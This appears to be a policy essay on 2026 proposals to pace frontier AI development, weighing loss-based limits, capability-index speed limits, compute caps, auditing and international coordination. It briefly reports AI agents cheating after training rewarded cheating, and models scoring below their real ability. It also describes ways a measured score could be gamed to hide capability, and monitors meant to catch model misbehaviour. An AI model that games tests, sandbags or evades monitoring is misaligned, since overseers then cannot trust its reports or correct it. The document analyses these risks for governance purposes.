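*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole frontier together. The statement asks only for the option to slow down, and it commits nobody to anything. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing pacing mechanisms without waiting for the government.

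Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives embedded evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

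In early September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also wrote that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choice.

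On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that, according to an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt its competitive position. But the essay names no outsider who checked the pause, and having paused once does not oblige OpenAI to do it again.

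Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation. Three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a duty to pace the frontier more generally. Anthropic has voluntarily taken what he calls first steps towards following these principles, and hopes to formalise them. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and opposes weakening companies' existing liability, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

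Two proposals would bind companies if they passed. The draft SAFE AI Act would limit the growth of capabilities, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after becoming law. In that time, models would gain 21 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the earlier trend of 14 points a year, or 42 points at double that pace. California's SB 27, introduced on 7 December, could also limit the pace of AI research. If it passes in 2027 as an ordinary bill, it would take effect in January 2028. In early December 2026, no law required any developer to slow down, and none of the leading companies had publicly bound itself to a specific speed.

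### What would the limit measure?

Pachocki's preferred measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over the whole text. A lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. Models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

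Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A measure that registers such a change is useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for publishing figures that competitors can also use to see where it stands.

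The loss has a serious flaw as a limit because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists by model. The scores are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
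| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ceiling at a loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face attack supports his warning, since OpenAI traced some of its agents' cheating to training that had rewarded cheating.

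The loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each one tests on its own code and models split text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 10. If one splits the line into 10 tokens and the other into 13, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes this point about Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for the difference in tokens is easy, and they are probably right, since companies could measure the loss per character on a shared set of texts.

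Deliberate cheating would be harder to deal with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. A subtler version might assign a probability of two in a billion to a symbol that makes up one token in 200. That adds about 0.1 to the average loss, so a model that should score 0.70 would appear to score 0.80, and few users would notice the missing symbol.

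### Speed limits on a capabilities index

An index of test results includes gains from every stage of training. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress at that pace, or about two months at twice that pace.

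A rule could allow a gain of 14 points in any twelve months, which would cap the frontier at 188 until November 2027. A company improving at 28 points a year would use up its allowance in six months and then have to wait another six. A quarterly limit of 3.5 points would prevent such bursts, but the scores are not precise enough for it. Epoch AI gave a range of 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154 in November 2025, and that range is wider than the step from 169 to 174.

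An index can also mislead about danger. Suppose an index averages five tests, one on AI research and the others on subjects such as history. A developer could raise its model's research score by 20 points, let the other four fall by five each, and report no progress. Companies now want high scores, but a speed limit would make them want low ones, and models can already score below their real ability. There are also too few tests hard enough for the best models, which would make progress look slower than it is. METR warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

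Kaplan therefore favours using several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This is better than a single number because a trick that lowers one score may not affect the others. It also makes the rule more complicated, and somebody would have to decide what happens when the measures give conflicting results.

### Who checks, and what happens at the limit?

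Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and sometimes train a copy of the model further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do this, provided that the company cannot redact their finding on whether it is over the limit.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate their computing power. It also recommends that outside evaluators monitor these measurements. They would show whether a slowdown was real, but they would not limit the speed of progress.

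Under Pachocki's proposal, a developer at the limit would wait for a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Its researchers could keep looking for better methods in the meantime. If they found improvements worth 14 points during a one-year wait, the company could use them all at once when the limit lifted, and everyone else would face a year's progress in a single release. A thief or competitor who obtained the methods could use them without waiting. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused methods an overhang. They support the proposal anyway, because it still provides extra time and regulators could raise the limit gradually.

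Limiting the research itself would leave fewer unused discoveries. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest capping the computing power a company uses to make models more capable. A company that used 60% of its chips for this might have to cut the share to 30% and use the rest to serve customers or study safety. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work that companies cannot get around by relabelling what they do, and would rather count some harmless research than miss research that speeds up AI.

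Limiting the computing power used for AI research looks like the most promising approach, because recursive self-improvement depends on experiments, which need chips. Computing use is also easier to check than a model's capabilities, because it leaves billing and power records, whereas an auditor has to get the model to demonstrate a capability. But a fixed cap would not keep the speed of progress constant. If AI made each experiment twice as informative, half the computing power would produce as much progress as before, so a regulator would still need to measure capabilities to decide when to tighten the cap. A company could also quickly move its chips back to research if the rule ended.

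### Would developers use the extra time well?

Amodei concedes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

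The changes OpenAI made within weeks of the Hugging Face attack partly support this. But the company had a clear problem and a strong reason to solve it. Developers under a general speed limit would have neither, and as Lorica notes, they could spend the time finding better ways to train models.

Pacing would need to come with money for fixing software flaws, because extra time alone would give defenders limited help. At the rate maintainers have been patching the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software, another year would fix only about a quarter of those still open in November.

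Nobody has explained very clearly how a pause at the limit would end. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues that there is no known way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find one soon. METR's reviews give this some support, since METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate even for models whose risk it accepted was low. A better monitor is at least a milestone that people could test, for instance by planting known misbehaviour in a model's work and measuring how much of it the monitor catches. Without a test like this agreed in advance, a company under commercial pressure will probably decide that it has learned enough to resume.

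OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, so delaying its development would delay that work too. A cap on capability research would partly address this concern, because existing models could still work on safety. But safety researchers would have to wait longer for stronger assistants, which is a loss if those assistants would have been trustworthy.

### What waiting would cost

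Amodei himself makes the best case against delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Unlike the biology filters on Claude Opus 4, a speed limit affects every user, because it postpones better models even for people whose work has nothing to do with the danger. They would keep their current models, though, and much of the time needed to develop a medicine goes into clinical trials, which a stronger model would only partly shorten.

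By a rough calculation, a short delay to advanced AI would need to lower the risk of human extinction only slightly to save more lives than it loses. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and pacing delays this by six months, so that 5 million more people die. With 8 billion people alive, the delay still saves lives overall if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at several per cent and thinks the extra time would be useful will readily accept the delay, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the true probability may be zero, will not. This does not settle the matter, because the calculation counts only people alive today and ignores smaller disasters and economic losses.

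### Rivals who do not slow down

A country that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and cut their speed by half, a rival at full speed catches up after 18 months. The Americans make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so the delay is nine months. If they stop completely, the rival catches up after nine months and the delay is the same. To get Amodei's extra year or two, the United States would need either China's cooperation or a longer lead than Bengio and colleagues estimate. This calculation understates the delay a little, because rivals learn partly by copying the leaders and would slow down somewhat when the leaders did.

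Amodei wants to protect America's lead with export controls on chips while seeking an agreement with China. He welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with Beijing, which would be useful after an accident but would not let either side check how fast the other is progressing. China has dismissed the idea of pacing as a "Cold War tactic", and a government would understandably be suspicious of an offer to slow down together from a country that is restricting that government's access to chips. An agreement would have to limit American companies in ways that Chinese inspectors could verify, and no proposal yet explains how they could do so without learning the companies' secrets.

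Coordination between American companies also carries legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the companies' leaders, by publicly supporting a slowdown, in effect agreed to restrict competition. Supporting the same policy in public is not normally an illegal agreement, and companies are generally free to ask for regulation. A private deal to release weaker products would be much riskier legally, even if the companies had good motives.

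Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had argued that safety work need not wait for one. Both can be right, since companies can already share findings about monitoring but would be unwise to agree on how fast to develop AI. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. A law that limited the pace would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government and would not need to make a deal with each other.

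### Too convenient, or too weak?

The technology critic Dave Karpf objects that pacing serves the interests of the leading firms. Whether it does depends partly on the design. Suppose the leader has a score of 174 and a competitor has 160. A rule that lets everyone gain seven points a year keeps the leader 14 points ahead for as long as it lasts. A common ceiling of 180 leaves the leader six points of room and the competitor 20, so it works against the leader. Pachocki proposes a ceiling, and his company, OpenAI, is one of the two leaders, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely. However, a vague call for "pacing" doesn't constrain a company and can also advertise how powerful its models are. A company would best show its sincerity by supporting a limit that an outsider measures and that the company would reach first.

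Others think the proposals do far too little. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until there are agreed rules. Mowshowitz thinks that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic encourages everyone else to race, and that its idea of responsible practice is still badly inadequate. Amodei thinks a stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

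The critics are right that a speed limit alone only postpones the danger. If models become uncontrollable at some level of ability, halving the speed of progress doubles the time it takes to reach that level but doesn't prevent them from reaching it. A ceiling on ability that rises only when developers meet a safety milestone would prevent this, but if nobody ever met the milestone, the ceiling would amount to the full stop that Amodei rejects.
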